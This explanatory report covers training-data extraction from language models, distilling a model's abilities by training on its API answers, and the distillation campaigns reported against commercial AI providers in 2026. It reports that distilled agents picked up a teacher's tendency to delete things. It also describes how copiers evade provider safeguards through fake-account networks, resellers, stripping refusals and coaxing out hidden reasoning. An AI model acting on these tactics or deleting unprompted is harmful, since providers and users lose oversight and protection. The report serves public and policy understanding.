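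Language models can memorise passages from their training data and repeat them, even though they do not store the examples separately. In 2023, Nasr and colleagues extracted training text from commercial models that developers had already trained to behave as assistants. According to Liu and colleagues, models have repeated emails, code and long passages of prose. A provider may therefore disclose personal or copyrighted material without ever sharing its training files.

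Liu and colleagues propose a measure of this risk called (*l*, *b*)-inextractability. An API meets the standard if any caller would need at least 2^*b* queries on average to make the model produce any protected passage of *l* tokens. This minimum average is 1 query when *b* is 0 and 1,024 when *b* is 10, and it doubles each time *b* increases by 1.

To estimate *b*, they give the model the text that comes before a passage and check how highly it ranks each correct next token. Suppose that the correct tokens in a four-token passage rank first, first, second and fourth. A caller who knew these ranks could make the model choose evenly between its top two candidates at the third position and among its top four at the last. The chance of getting the whole passage would be

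1 × 1 × ½ × ¼ = 1/8

This takes eight attempts on average, and since 8 = 2³, *b* is 3.

A real attacker would not know the ranks without already having the passage, so the estimate deliberately errs towards making extraction look easier than it is. However, it only covers prompting with the original preceding text. Liu and colleagues chose that prompt because others did no better in their experiments, but someone may still find a better one.

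Their main argument is that existing privacy tests do not measure how easily text can be extracted. A common test asks whether an outsider can tell that a particular text was in the training data. That depends on how much training on the text raised the model's probability of producing it, whereas extraction depends on how high that probability is after training. A famous line from a novel may be easy to extract even if one more copy in the training data made little difference to its probability. Conversely, training might raise the probability of an obscure email from one in a trillion to one in a billion. An outsider could then detect that the email was in the training data but would have almost no chance of extracting it.

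The same problem affects differential privacy, which adds noise during training so that no single example changes the model much. Liu and colleagues prove that this guarantee does not ensure a low risk of extraction. In their tests on GPT-2, differential privacy reduced extraction somewhat, but stricter settings reduced it little further.

They also tested Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model from Meta, on passages from books. About 20% of the passages were extractable at *b* = 32. Additional training to follow instructions and avoid repeating text reduced this to 0.4%, and API limits reduced it further to 0.03%. But *b* = 32 corresponds to about 4.3 billion attempts at a single passage, so the figures are more useful for comparing defences than for predicting how much of a book someone could extract from the model.

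Other passages took far fewer attempts to extract. For many ten-token passages of web text, someone with access to Llama-3.1-8B needed close to one attempt, while someone guessing with a different language model would have needed about 1,000. Text was easier to extract from larger models than from smaller ones, and code and books were easier to extract than other kinds of text.

In the emails used to fine-tune GPT-2, repetitive boilerplate, such as form letters, and very distinctive text were especially vulnerable to extraction. Distinctive text has few plausible continuations once the opening is known. Developers often remove near-duplicates from training data to reduce memorisation, but Liu and colleagues warn that doing this carelessly could make the remaining text more distinctive and so easier to extract.

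Some passages that were not in the training data were also easy to extract, presumably because they were predictable, so easy extraction does not prove that a model trained on a passage. This matters more for deciding whether a model has leaked a private record than for copyright, where the concern may be that the model reproduces the text at all.

Liu and colleagues ran these experiments on open-weight models, which let them see every token's probability. Outsiders can't do the same with a hosted model that returns only text. Withholding log-probabilities therefore makes extraction harder, but it also means that only the provider can measure the risk this way.

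## Copying a capability by training on a model's answers

Distillation copies a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. The original model is the teacher and the copy is the student. Developers often distil their own models to get smaller ones that cost less to run. Distilling somebody else's model works in much the same way, except that the copier sees only what the API returns.

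### From prompts to a trained student

The copier first chooses prompts that exercise the ability they want to copy. A few thousand questions from a public collection may be enough for one skill, while a general assistant needs prompts on almost everything people ask about. The copier then sends each prompt to the teacher model, saves the answers and throws out obvious failures.

Next they fine-tune the student, usually an open-weight model, so that it gives the teacher's answers high probability. If *x* is a prompt, *y*₁ to *y*_T are the tokens of the teacher's answer and *θ* stands for the student's weights, the loss on this example is

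*L*(*θ*) = −Σₜ log *p*_θ(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ₋₁)

At each position, the student's input is the prompt and the teacher's answer so far. The loss is larger when the student assigns a lower probability to the teacher's next token. Suppose an answer has three tokens, and the student assigns them probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9. With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.69 + 0.22 + 0.11 = 1.02. If training raises the probabilities to 0.9, 0.95 and 0.99, the loss falls to 0.17.

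A company that distils its own model can also train the student on the probabilities the teacher gave to every possible next token. These carry more information than the text, which shows only the tokens the teacher sampled. An API that returns log-probabilities gives an outsider at most some of these probabilities.

Finally, the copier tests the student on questions that were not in the training data, because otherwise a good score might only show that it had memorised the answers. The copier can measure the student's accuracy, how often it agrees with the teacher, or how much it improved. Dai and Dong (2026), in *Let Them Steal*, define the copier's success as improvement, which is the student's score after copying minus its score before. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on up to 2,000 answers by GPT-4.1 on medicine, finance or law. A model of that size can already answer some medical questions,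 so its final score alone would overstate what it had learned from the teacher.

### Final answers, reasoning and grades

The copier can train the student on several kinds of output, including final answers and reasoning traces. In one problem from GSM8K, a collection of school maths questions, George visited 6 countries, Joseph half as many as George, Patrick three times as many as Joseph, and Zack twice as many as Patrick. If the training data gives only the final answer, that Zack visited 18, the student has to learn how to get there from the question without being shown the steps. A reasoning trace includes the steps (3, then 9, then 18), and the student is trained to reproduce each one.

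In *The Distillation Game*, Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) measured how much training on reasoning helps. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, a small open-weight model, on reasoning from three commercial models and compared it with a version trained only on questions and final answers. They tested both versions on GSM8K and MATH, a harder set of problems.

| Training data | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
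| None | 0.76% | 1.01% |
| Questions and final answers | 3.43% | 11.25% |
| Reasoning from Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 51.75% | 12.09% |
| Reasoning from Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.57% | 16.33% |
| Reasoning from GPT-5.4 mini | 54.78% | 14.83% |

Training on reasoning raised scores by about 50 percentage points more than training on final answers on the easier problems, and by one to five points more on the harder ones. Some of the large gain may have come from learning to use skills the student already had, because the untrained student scored below 1% on school maths, which suggests that it often failed to set out an answer in the form the test expected. The students also learned from summaries of reasoning, though less than from full traces.

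The copier can also use the teacher to grade the student's work. The student produces several attempts at a task, the teacher scores or ranks them, and further training makes the better attempts more likely. This corrects mistakes the student actually makes, whereas the teacher's own answers show only what the teacher would have written. Grading is most useful for tasks such as essay writing, which have no single right answer. In mathematics and programming, the copier can often check attempts automatically, without the teacher.

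### The price of a data set

The cost of collecting the answers depends on the number of examples (*N*), the tokens in each prompt and answer (*a* and *b*), and the prices per million tokens for input and output (*P*_in and *P*_out):

cost = *N* × (*a* × *P*_in + *b* × *P*_out) / 1,000,000

The table uses illustrative prices of $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, with 200 tokens per prompt. The larger data sets have 800,000 examples, the same number DeepSeek used to train the student models in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), its paper on a reasoning model of that name.

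| Hypothetical data set | Examples | Tokens per answer | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths with worked solutions | 5,000 | 500 | About $40 |
| Broad set, final answers only | 800,000 | 300 | About $4,100 |
| Broad set with long reasoning | 800,000 | 4,000 | About $48,500 |

These totals leave out the computing cost of training the student and the cost of any answers the copier discards. A provider may also charge for reasoning tokens that it does not show. Grading can cost more than buying the reasoning, because the teacher has to process every attempt. If it graded eight attempts of 4,000 tokens for each of the 800,000 prompts, the bill would exceed $80,000, even though each grade is only a few tokens long.

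Collecting 800,000 answers at one per second would take just over nine days. Recovering the exact weights of a model the size of Kimi K3 would take far more answers, at least 750 million.

### Copying a tool that does one thing

Suppose a company hosts a tool that predicts how a mutation affects a protein's stability, which an engineer might use to make a laundry enzyme survive hot water. A customer submits a sequence and receives one number, so each query provides one labelled example for training a copy. The copy is usually trained to minimize the squared difference between its number and the tool's.

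A protein of 100 amino acids has 1,900 possible single changes, because each position could hold any of 19 alternatives. Querying all of them would cost a copier about three cents at Ginkgo's lowest advertised price of $0.17 per million tokens, assuming one token per amino acid. The copier would then no longer need the tool for single changes to that protein.

Changing two positions at once gives about 1.8 million variants, which would cost about $30 to query. The copier could instead add up the effects of the single changes, but the estimate would be wrong whenever the two positions interact. There are 1.1 billion ways to change three positions, and querying them all would cost almost $19,000. None of these answers would help much with an unrelated protein, because the copy is reliable only near the inputs the copier queried, unless the student model had already been trained on proteins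 more generally. The copy also learns to match the tool's predictions rather than the protein's real stability, so it repeats the tool's mistakes.

Krishna, Tomar and colleagues (2019), in *Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs*, ran a comparable experiment on models built for narrow text tasks. They fine-tuned BERT, a language model from Google, for four tasks and treated the results as hosted models. To copy each one, they trained a fresh BERT on its answers to queries that were mostly nonsense. Some queries were random strings of words, while others paired real Wikipedia passages with questions made of words picked at random from the passage. They estimated the costs from Google's prices for similar services.

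| Task | Queries | Estimated cost | Original's score | Copy from random words | Copy from Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is a sentence positive or negative? | 67,349 | $62 | 93.1% | 90.1% | 91.4% |
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 392,702 | $388 | 85.8% | 76.3% | 77.8% |
| Find the answer in a passage | 87,599 | $115 | 90.6 | 79.1 | 86.1 |
| Answer yes or no from a passage | 9,427 | $5 | 76.1% | Training failed | 66.8% |

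The scores in the third row measure how much an answer's words overlap with the correct answer's, up to 100. In the last row, always choosing the more common answer would score 62.1%, so the $5 copy had learned little. A copy made with fifty times as many queries, which cost $516, reached 72.7%.

Nonsense queries worked surprisingly well, but mainly because the student model had already been trained on English. When Krishna and colleagues used a student without BERT's general training, it scored 79.5 on the passage task after learning from the original model's answers to real questions, but only 58.9 after learning from its answers to the Wikipedia-based nonsense. Someone copying a protein tool faces the same choice between starting with a student already trained in the field and choosing queries close to the intended use.

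Some of a model's answers are more worth copying than others. Krishna and colleagues trained five versions of the passage model that differed only in their random starting point. All five scored about the same on real questions, but their average agreement on the Wikipedia-based nonsense queries was only 53 out of 100. The queries on which the versions agreed made better training data, because an answer that varies between such versions is partly an accident of training. If a copier sends a stability tool sequences very unlike those the tool was trained on, many of the numbers it returns may also be accidents of training.

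### Style without substance in 2023

Copying a general assistant is much harder. After ChatGPT's release, several groups fine-tuned open models on its answers and claimed to have nearly matched it. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested this claim by training models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens. They gathered their broad data set from conversations that people had already posted online, so they didn't have to query the API for it and no rate limit could have stopped them.

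About 70 crowd workers compared the students' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which model had written which, and rated roughly 70% of the best student's answers as equal or better. But on tests of factual knowledge, coding and problem solving, the students did no better than they had before the training, and sometimes did worse.

The student models had mostly learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the model that hadn't been trained on its answers also used a list 13% of the time, and the most heavily trained student did so 81% of the time. A second answer from ChatGPT used a list about as often as that student did. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. One student explained the difference between two machine-learning methods in the same tidy format as ChatGPT but got all of it wrong. Crowd workers without the relevant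 expertise could easily miss such errors.

Training a model to copy ChatGPT on one narrow task worked better. Gudibande and colleagues started with ten question-and-answer pairs about facts found on Wikipedia and had ChatGPT write 6,000 more. Training on these raised the 13-billion-parameter student's score on a test of such questions from 20% to 27%, compared with 31% for ChatGPT. Training on the broad conversations instead lowered the student's score to 15%.

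Gudibande and colleagues concluded that developers would gain more from building better base models than from imitation. They believed that a little fine-tuning mostly teaches a model to draw on knowledge it already has. They estimated that a weak base model would need a data set closer in size to the one used for a model's main training to match ChatGPT broadly.

### What DeepSeek's students learned

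DeepSeek got much better results in 2025 by fine-tuning Qwen and Llama models on 800,000 samples generated with DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek owned the teacher model, so this distillation was authorized, whether or not the allegations about how it trained R1 itself are true. The table shows the share of questions each student model answered correctly on the first attempt in AIME 2024 (competition mathematics), GPQA Diamond (advanced science) and LiveCodeBench (programming).

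| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student, Qwen 1.5B | 28.9% | 33.8% | 16.9% |
| Student, Qwen 7B | 55.5% | 49.1% | 37.6% |
| Student, Llama 8B | 50.4% | 49.0% | 39.6% |
| Student, Qwen 14B | 69.7% | 59.1% | 53.1% |
| Student, Qwen 32B | 72.6% | 62.1% | 57.2% |
| Student, Llama 70B | 70.0% | 65.2% | 57.5% |
| GPT-4o, for comparison | 9.3% | 49.9% | 32.9% |

The 32-billion-parameter student came within about seven points of the teacher, which scored 79.8% on AIME. The smallest student easily beat GPT-4o at competition mathematics but was well behind GPT-4o in science and programming. Learning to work through mathematics step by step did not give it the knowledge that the other tests require. The comparison with GPT-4o also makes the students look stronger, because GPT-4o does not write out long reasoning before it answers. OpenAI's o1, which does reason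 this way, scored 79.2% on AIME.

DeepSeek also checked whether the student could have learned as much without a teacher. It trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions and training makes the correct ones more likely. After more than 10,000 steps, that model scored 47.0% on AIME, compared with 72.6% for the distilled model.

Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) found the opposite in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a range of open-weight models by each method on the same maths questions, and reinforcement learning gave better results in all but one case. Much of the difference probably comes from the choice of teacher. Their teacher was usually a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, so the larger students had little to gain from it, while DeepSeek's students learned from a far stronger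 model.

The best results came from distillation followed by reinforcement learning, though limited resources meant that Javaheri and colleagues tested this combination only on models of up to 3 billion parameters. Distillation increased the number of problems that a student could solve at least once in many attempts, and reinforcement learning then made it find those solutions more reliably. DeepSeek skipped the reinforcement learning stage but expected that it would have improved its students substantially. A copier who continues training after distillation may be able to exceed the teacher's ability, which Gudibande and colleagues had treated as a rough ceiling for an imitation, at least where answers can be checked automatically.

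### Why the 2023 finding did not settle the matter

DeepSeek's success does not show that the 2023 measurements were wrong, because the two experiments used different models and training data. The largest student in 2023 was a first-generation Llama model with 13 billion parameters, while DeepSeek's students had up to 70 billion and came from stronger model families. DeepSeek also trained them on data built largely to teach reasoning, rather than the ordinary conversations used in 2023. If its samples averaged 4,000 tokens, as in the cost calculation above, its data set was about twenty times the size of the largest one in 2023.

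The two groups also tested different things. A model cannot work out an obscure fact it never learned, and even 100,000 conversations contain only a tiny fraction of the facts ChatGPT could supply. But a method for solving equations also works on problems outside the student's training data, so a limited number of examples can teach a general skill. DeepSeek's smallest student fits this pattern, as it was strong in mathematics and weak in science.

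Gudibande and colleagues acknowledged several of these limits. They had used only simple ways of collecting answers and had not tried using the teacher to guide reinforcement learning. They also warned that ChatGPT might have seen some of the test questions in training, which would have made the gap between it and the students look larger than it was. Their advice about base models has held up, since DeepSeek's larger students also performed better. The paper's title calls imitation a "false promise", which is accurate for broad imitation by weak students but not for a capable student copying a particular skill.

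### Whether safeguards survive copying

Training a student model on a provider's answers cannot copy the provider's account checks, classifiers or usage logs, because they are not in the answers. If the answers include refusals, the student may learn to refuse too.

DeepSeek's safety tests suggest how much safety depends on checks the provider runs outside the model. Its service searches users' messages for risky keywords and has another model review the flagged conversations. On 1,120 test questions, R1 gave unsafe answers to 25.2% without this system and 8.5% with it. In a separate test, many of R1's failures involved copyrighted material such as song lyrics, so not every failure is dangerous. Still, a student that imitated R1 perfectly would behave like the unprotected model unless its owner built a similar system around it.

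The evidence on whether refusals transfer is mixed. Gudibande and colleagues found that their students became less toxic as they trained on more of ChatGPT's answers, partly because they learned to refuse as it did. In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026), the teachers refused almost every time a hidden trigger appeared in the prompt, but students trained on their text learned little of this behaviour. Students trained on the teachers' token probabilities could learn much more. The result suggests that training on text transfers broad habits better than behaviour that appears only in rare situations, although a hidden trigger is not an ordinary safety rule. Many safety refusals are also rare, especially in data collected with harmless prompts.

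The copier can also delete refusals from the data before training, or fine-tune the student later so that it stops refusing. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues, 2026) found that training an open-source model on the outputs of safeguarded models closed about 40% of the gap in harmful capability between it and an unrestricted leading model.

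A student can also pick up its teacher's unsafe behavior. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) describes software agents that picked up a teacher's tendency to delete things. In one set-up, students with 8 billion parameters deleted things in 35.5% of cases, compared with 1.2% without the teacher's influence. The rate varied from 8.8% to 59.8% between training runs that differed only in their random seed, so testing one copy would be a poor guide to how the next will behave. *Repairing the Trustworthiness of Distilled Language Models* (2026) reports that distillation can also change a model's social biases in ways that ordinary performance tests miss. Someone who checks only whether the student solves the same problems as the teacher may know very little about the rest of its behavior.

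### What makes a copy succeed

A copy's performance depends heavily on the student's starting ability, sometimes more than on the teacher's. When Krishna and colleagues copied the same passage-answering model into three different students, the weakest scored 81.2, the middle one 86.1 and the strongest 89.2, even though the strongest had a different architecture from the original. Allouah and colleagues also trained their small Llama model on full reasoning from an open-weight teacher with only 7 billion parameters. It scored about 57% on GSM8K, slightly higher than after training on the output of any of the three commercial models. A stronger teacher helps little if the student is too weak to learn from it or is trained without its full reasoning.

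How much data a copier needs depends largely on how broad the task is. In 2023, training a student model on six thousand examples closed most of the gap with the model it was copying on one kind of factual question. Training the same student instead on a far larger set of general conversations made it worse.

More queries usually help with a narrow task, but each one adds less than the last. On the passage task, about 8,800 queries built from Wikipedia text produced a copy that scored 72.4. Ten times as many raised the score to 86.1, and a hundred times as many raised it to 89.4, just below the original's 90.6. This pattern can fail with a general-purpose model. In *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) went from 100 to 10,000 queries without a steady gain in ability.

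How much a copier gains from seeing more than the final answer depends on the task. For the three classification tools, Krishna and colleagues found that a copier who received only the chosen label did almost as well as one who also saw the probabilities. The label-only copy scored 91.3% rather than 91.4% on the first task, and less than a point lower on the others, so hiding the probabilities would hardly have protected those tools. Hiding a model's reasoning hinders a copier more, because a final answer in mathematics leaves out most of what the student model needs to learn.

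A provider can limit the number of queries and the detail of its answers, but it cannot control which model a copier trains or for what task. Each stronger open-weight release gives copiers a better model to start from. It also leaves them less to copy, so imitation is most worthwhile for skills that the newest hosted models have and open-weight models still lack.

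## Reported copying campaigns against commercial models

OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distilling its models as early as January 2025, according to ITPro's *What is AI distillation?*. In 2026 Google, Anthropic and the US government made similar complaints, mostly about Chinese companies. The complaints are about distillation without permission, usually through false accounts, which the accusers call "adversarial" or "illicit". Most of the public record is summaries by the targeted companies, which can see what reached their own systems much better than what anyone did with the answers.

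### Three reports in February 2026

On 12 February OpenAI wrote to the US House select committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* quotes passages in which OpenAI accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American companies' work. OpenAI wrote that, besides collecting reasoning traces, Chinese developers now generated and cleaned training data on a large scale, trained on preferences between answers, and used unauthorised resellers to get around OpenAI's controls. Just Security, a law and policy publication, notes that OpenAI also told the committee that DeepSeek employees had written code to access American models.

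Google published its own complaint the same day, describing a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts that aimed to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models* reported that Google blamed companies and researchers looking for a competitive edge but did not single out any company.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) followed on 23 February with more detail. Anthropic counted over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and attributed them "with high confidence" to three Chinese companies.

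| Company | Exchanges | Main targets | Basis for attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, politically safe answers to sensitive questions | Request metadata that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis, computer vision | Request metadata that matched senior employees' public profiles |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use by software agents | Request metadata, infrastructure and the company's public product plans |

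DeepSeek sent less than 1% of the exchanges, but some of its prompts were well suited to training. They asked Claude to grade answers, or to write out the reasoning that might have led to a finished response. MiniMax sent about four-fifths of the exchanges. Anthropic detected that campaign while it was still running, and when Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

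Anthropic does not sell Claude in China. It says the three companies reached the model through services that resell access using large networks of fake accounts. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying requests with those of unrelated customers.

### Larger campaigns over the summer

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) attributes further campaigns to seven Chinese companies and gives counts for five of them.

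| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Alleged purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | Reasoning traces to train its Qwen models |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | Reasoning traces, some from its own customers' requests |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | Reasoning traces, some from its own customers' requests |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | Mostly cleaning reasoning traces it had collected |
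| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | New answers to conversations with users of its MiMo models |

Anthropic alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek silently forwarded some customers' requests to Claude. Moonshot customers who thought they were using Kimi received Claude's answers, and Moonshot saved at least some of the exchanges for training. One of these customers, an engineer working on a system for a Chinese state-owned company, unknowingly exposed internal code and working login credentials to an American provider.

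On 30 September OpenAI published *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, about attempts in July to obtain its models' hidden reasoning. OpenAI gives customers' software an encrypted copy of this reasoning to send back with the next request. The campaign's operators tried to get a model in one conversation to reveal the encrypted reasoning from another, but did not break the encryption itself. On 24 and 25 July OpenAI saw 16,000 such requests from more than 4,000 users. It then found related activity across more than 15,000 users and stopped it by 28 July.

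The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities* reported that OpenAI attributed a core cluster of this activity to people associated with Moonshot but did not know whether all the operators belonged to one group. OpenAI also described the requests as "not necessarily successful" and gave no success rate, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*. Outside researchers had shown in early July that a similar method worked on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Their tests are independent evidence of the weakness, but they don't show who exploited it.

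On 12 October, Anthropic announced that new safeguards had sharply reduced extraction, and accused Zhipu of trying to distil Claude while developing GLM-5.3. Zhipu did not immediately respond to Reuters, whose report appears in The Straits Times as *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. According to Anthropic's September report, Zhipu first tried to copy Fable's hacking skills, but gave up because Fable's cyber safeguards degraded the results. Its employees then switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model, whose safeguards they considered weaker.

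Anthropic had seen no attempts on Mythos, which only approved customers can use, so vetting may deter copiers.

### What the averages imply for account limits

In the February case, the average was

16,000,000 / 24,000 ≈ 670 exchanges per account

Anthropic did not say how long the accounts were active. If each lasted a month, 670 exchanges would be about 22 a day, and a programmer who uses Claude to edit code could send more than that in an afternoon. A limit low enough to stop the average account would therefore also have stopped many honest customers.

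A lower limit would also achieve little on its own. If Anthropic had allowed each account only 335 exchanges, the copiers could have made up the difference with another 24,000 accounts.

The number of exchanges per account varied widely around the average. Anthropic says Moonshot used "hundreds" of accounts for its 3.4 million exchanges, which works out at more than 3,400 each. The later reports allow a comparison by day.

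| Campaign | Exchanges | Accounts | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts on OpenAI's hidden reasoning, two days | 16,000 | Over 4,000 | About 2 |
| Moonshot's forwarded requests, ten days | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | About 6 |
| Xiaomi, 20 days | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 | About 13 |
| Zhipu's reasoning traces, ten days | 770,609 | 273 | About 280 |
| Alibaba at its peak, one day | Nearly 3 million | Over 3,500 | About 860 |

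The Zhipu figure assumes that all the exchanges went through the 273 accounts. A limit of 100 exchanges per account per day would have removed nearly 90% of Alibaba's peak traffic, but it would not have affected the three campaigns at the top of the table, judging by their average traffic per account. Alibaba could also replace accounts quickly. When Anthropic banned its first pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba moved its traffic to a second pool. A provider therefore has to find the accounts that belong together and limit the whole group.

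### Buying other people's conversations

A company can also train on a model's answers without sending any queries itself. Anthropic reports that SenseTime, another Chinese AI company, bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors. These people had used Claude through third-party applications or routing services, which logged the conversations and sold them.

Anthropic also alleges that MiniMax built its own resale service behind a shell company. The service sells access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models but not to any Chinese model, including MiniMax's own. Anthropic infers from this that MiniMax set it up to collect training data. The inference is plausible, but MiniMax could also have set it up to make money by reselling American models to people who cannot buy them directly.

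When a copier buys logs of other people's prompts and the model's answers, the provider has almost nothing to detect. The prompts are as varied as ordinary work because that is what people wrote them for. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) also says that copiers who buy such logs are much harder to stop because the original users were legitimate. Even a classifier that recognised every prompt written for copying would let these through, since the decision to train on the answers is made later and elsewhere.

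The buyer cannot choose the prompts, and the logs usually contain only what users could see, which may leave out the model's full reasoning. The logs may also contain private information that users never agreed to sell. But for a company that wants a model to be good at everyday coding, a large collection of real coding sessions may be better training material than prompts it invents.

Providers can ban an intermediary if they discover that it sells logs. Anthropic may have learned of SenseTime's purchases because SenseTime had also used Claude to write its distillation pipeline and monitor its training runs. A more careful buyer would use a different model for that work. Lawfare (2026) calls logs "a wonderful by-product" of the Chinese AI industry and says the US government probably lacks the leverage to change that.

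### Who did it, and how many exchanges count

Anthropic names the kinds of evidence behind its attributions, including internet addresses, request metadata and reports from other companies, but has not published the evidence. OpenAI offered even less for its claim about Moonshot. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, found no technical evidence for the attribution in OpenAI's post, and OpenAI declined to share more "for security reasons". Publishing such details would show copiers what to change, which is a good reason to keep them private, but outsiders still have to take the attribution on trust.

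Shared resellers make attribution harder. Anthropic found that some of the accounts Alibaba used also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. The provider cannot tell from such an account alone which company is behind each request, so it needs other clues, such as the metadata that pointed to named researchers.

OpenAI and Anthropic both accuse Moonshot of trying to obtain hidden reasoning by similar methods. Each accusation lends the other some support, but less than if the companies had investigated independently, because they share information about these campaigns. Both also have interests at stake. Anthropic used its February report to argue for export controls on advanced chips, a policy it already supported.

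The totals may overstate how much material went into training. Moonshot used some of its exchanges to answer customers' questions, and may not have saved them all. Alibaba also used Claude to help build its research infrastructure, which is prohibited for competitors but is not distillation. Anthropic does not break its totals down by use.

In September, three US security agencies backed the accusations. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies assert that these companies extracted billions of tokens from American models, "likely with Chinese government awareness". The agencies may have intelligence that the American companies lack, but the advisory gives no evidence that readers could check.

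The agencies also write that DeepSeek used 12 American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but this cannot be right as written. Their list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, months after DeepSeek released R1. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models or a longer period.

### How much the copies gained

A provider's logs record what a copier asked for, but not which answers it used or how good its model would have been without them. The accusers make very different claims about how much the answers helped. In a memo of 23 April, the White House wrote that models distilled in this way "do not replicate the full performance of the original" and only appear comparable on selected benchmarks (quoted in Lebovic, 2026, *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*). By September the three agencies were calling distillation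 the "critical core" of the Chinese companies' development. They based this on the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, which show how much the companies wanted the data but not how much it helped.

Other writers give the Chinese developers more credit. Lebovic thinks the White House's description was out of date by April and cites the hacking abilities of Zhipu's GLM 5.1. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026) argues that the simplest explanation for that model's results is that Z.ai "is very good at what they do", and notes that the GLM series goes back to 2021. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, wants policymakers to ask how much distillation contributes before they impose new restrictions.

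Skill and copying can both contribute to a model's performance. DeepSeek's student models improved greatly after training on 800,000 samples, and most of the campaigns collected more exchanges than that, so the volumes were large enough to matter. But a company whose model is already close to Claude in capability has less to gain from each answer than those student models did.

Experiments by the American companies give only a partial answer. Anthropic says it got significant improvements from fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected, but its September report gives no figures. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on 20 November, describes a narrower experiment. OpenAI trained copies of one student model on a teacher model's work in coding and defensive cybersecurity. The training data for one copy included the teacher's exact reasoning, while the data for another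 included only what customers see, including summaries of the reasoning.

After the initial training, the student with the exact reasoning usually did better on cybersecurity tests. After further reinforcement learning, it stayed ahead only when OpenAI allowed both students the most computing power tested for their answers, and it fell behind with less, according to OKdiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026). The experiment measures the extra value of hidden reasoning, not how much a student gains from the visible answers, which copiers can still get.

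The agencies also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading, because it leaves out the cost of data acquired through distillation. Adding the price of the queries would probably not change that figure much. At $15 per million output tokens, 16 million answers of 4,000 tokens each would cost about $960,000. The bigger omission would be the cost of the research that produced the copied model, which the copier did not have to pay.

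Measuring the gain directly would require training the same model with and without the copied data, which only the accused companies can do. Models trained since October may provide indirect evidence. If extraction has fallen as far as Anthropic says and copied data matters as much as the agencies claim, Chinese models should fall further behind. But bought logs, data from other providers and changes in the supply of chips could make the result hard to interpret.

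### Chinese replies and the charge of hypocrisy

Moonshot denied in July that it had made Kimi K3 by distillation, according to Tom's Hardware's report on OpenAI's accusation. On 9 September, China's Ministry of Commerce said the American accusations lacked factual and legal grounds and called distillation a widely used, neutral technique, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. Fudan University's commentary *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) likewise describes distillation as widely accepted in the industry. This does not answer the American companies' main complaint. They also accept distillation as a technique, but object to rivals using false accounts to distil their models without permission.

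The Commerce Ministry also claimed that the United States had "extensively distilled Chinese models", ITPro reported. In one reported example, the South China Morning Post found that the American company Thinking Machines had used models including Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its Inkling model, according to Tom's Hardware. But Moonshot publishes Kimi's weights, so a developer can run the model and collect its answers without opening any account with Moonshot, real or false.

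Critics in the West pointed out that American companies had also trained on material without its owners' permission. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a class action over more than seven million pirated books. OpenAI faces 12 copyright cases in New York. Computer Weekly asked Anthropic, OpenAI and Google how their own use of other people's work differed from what DeepSeek and the others had done. None had replied before publication.

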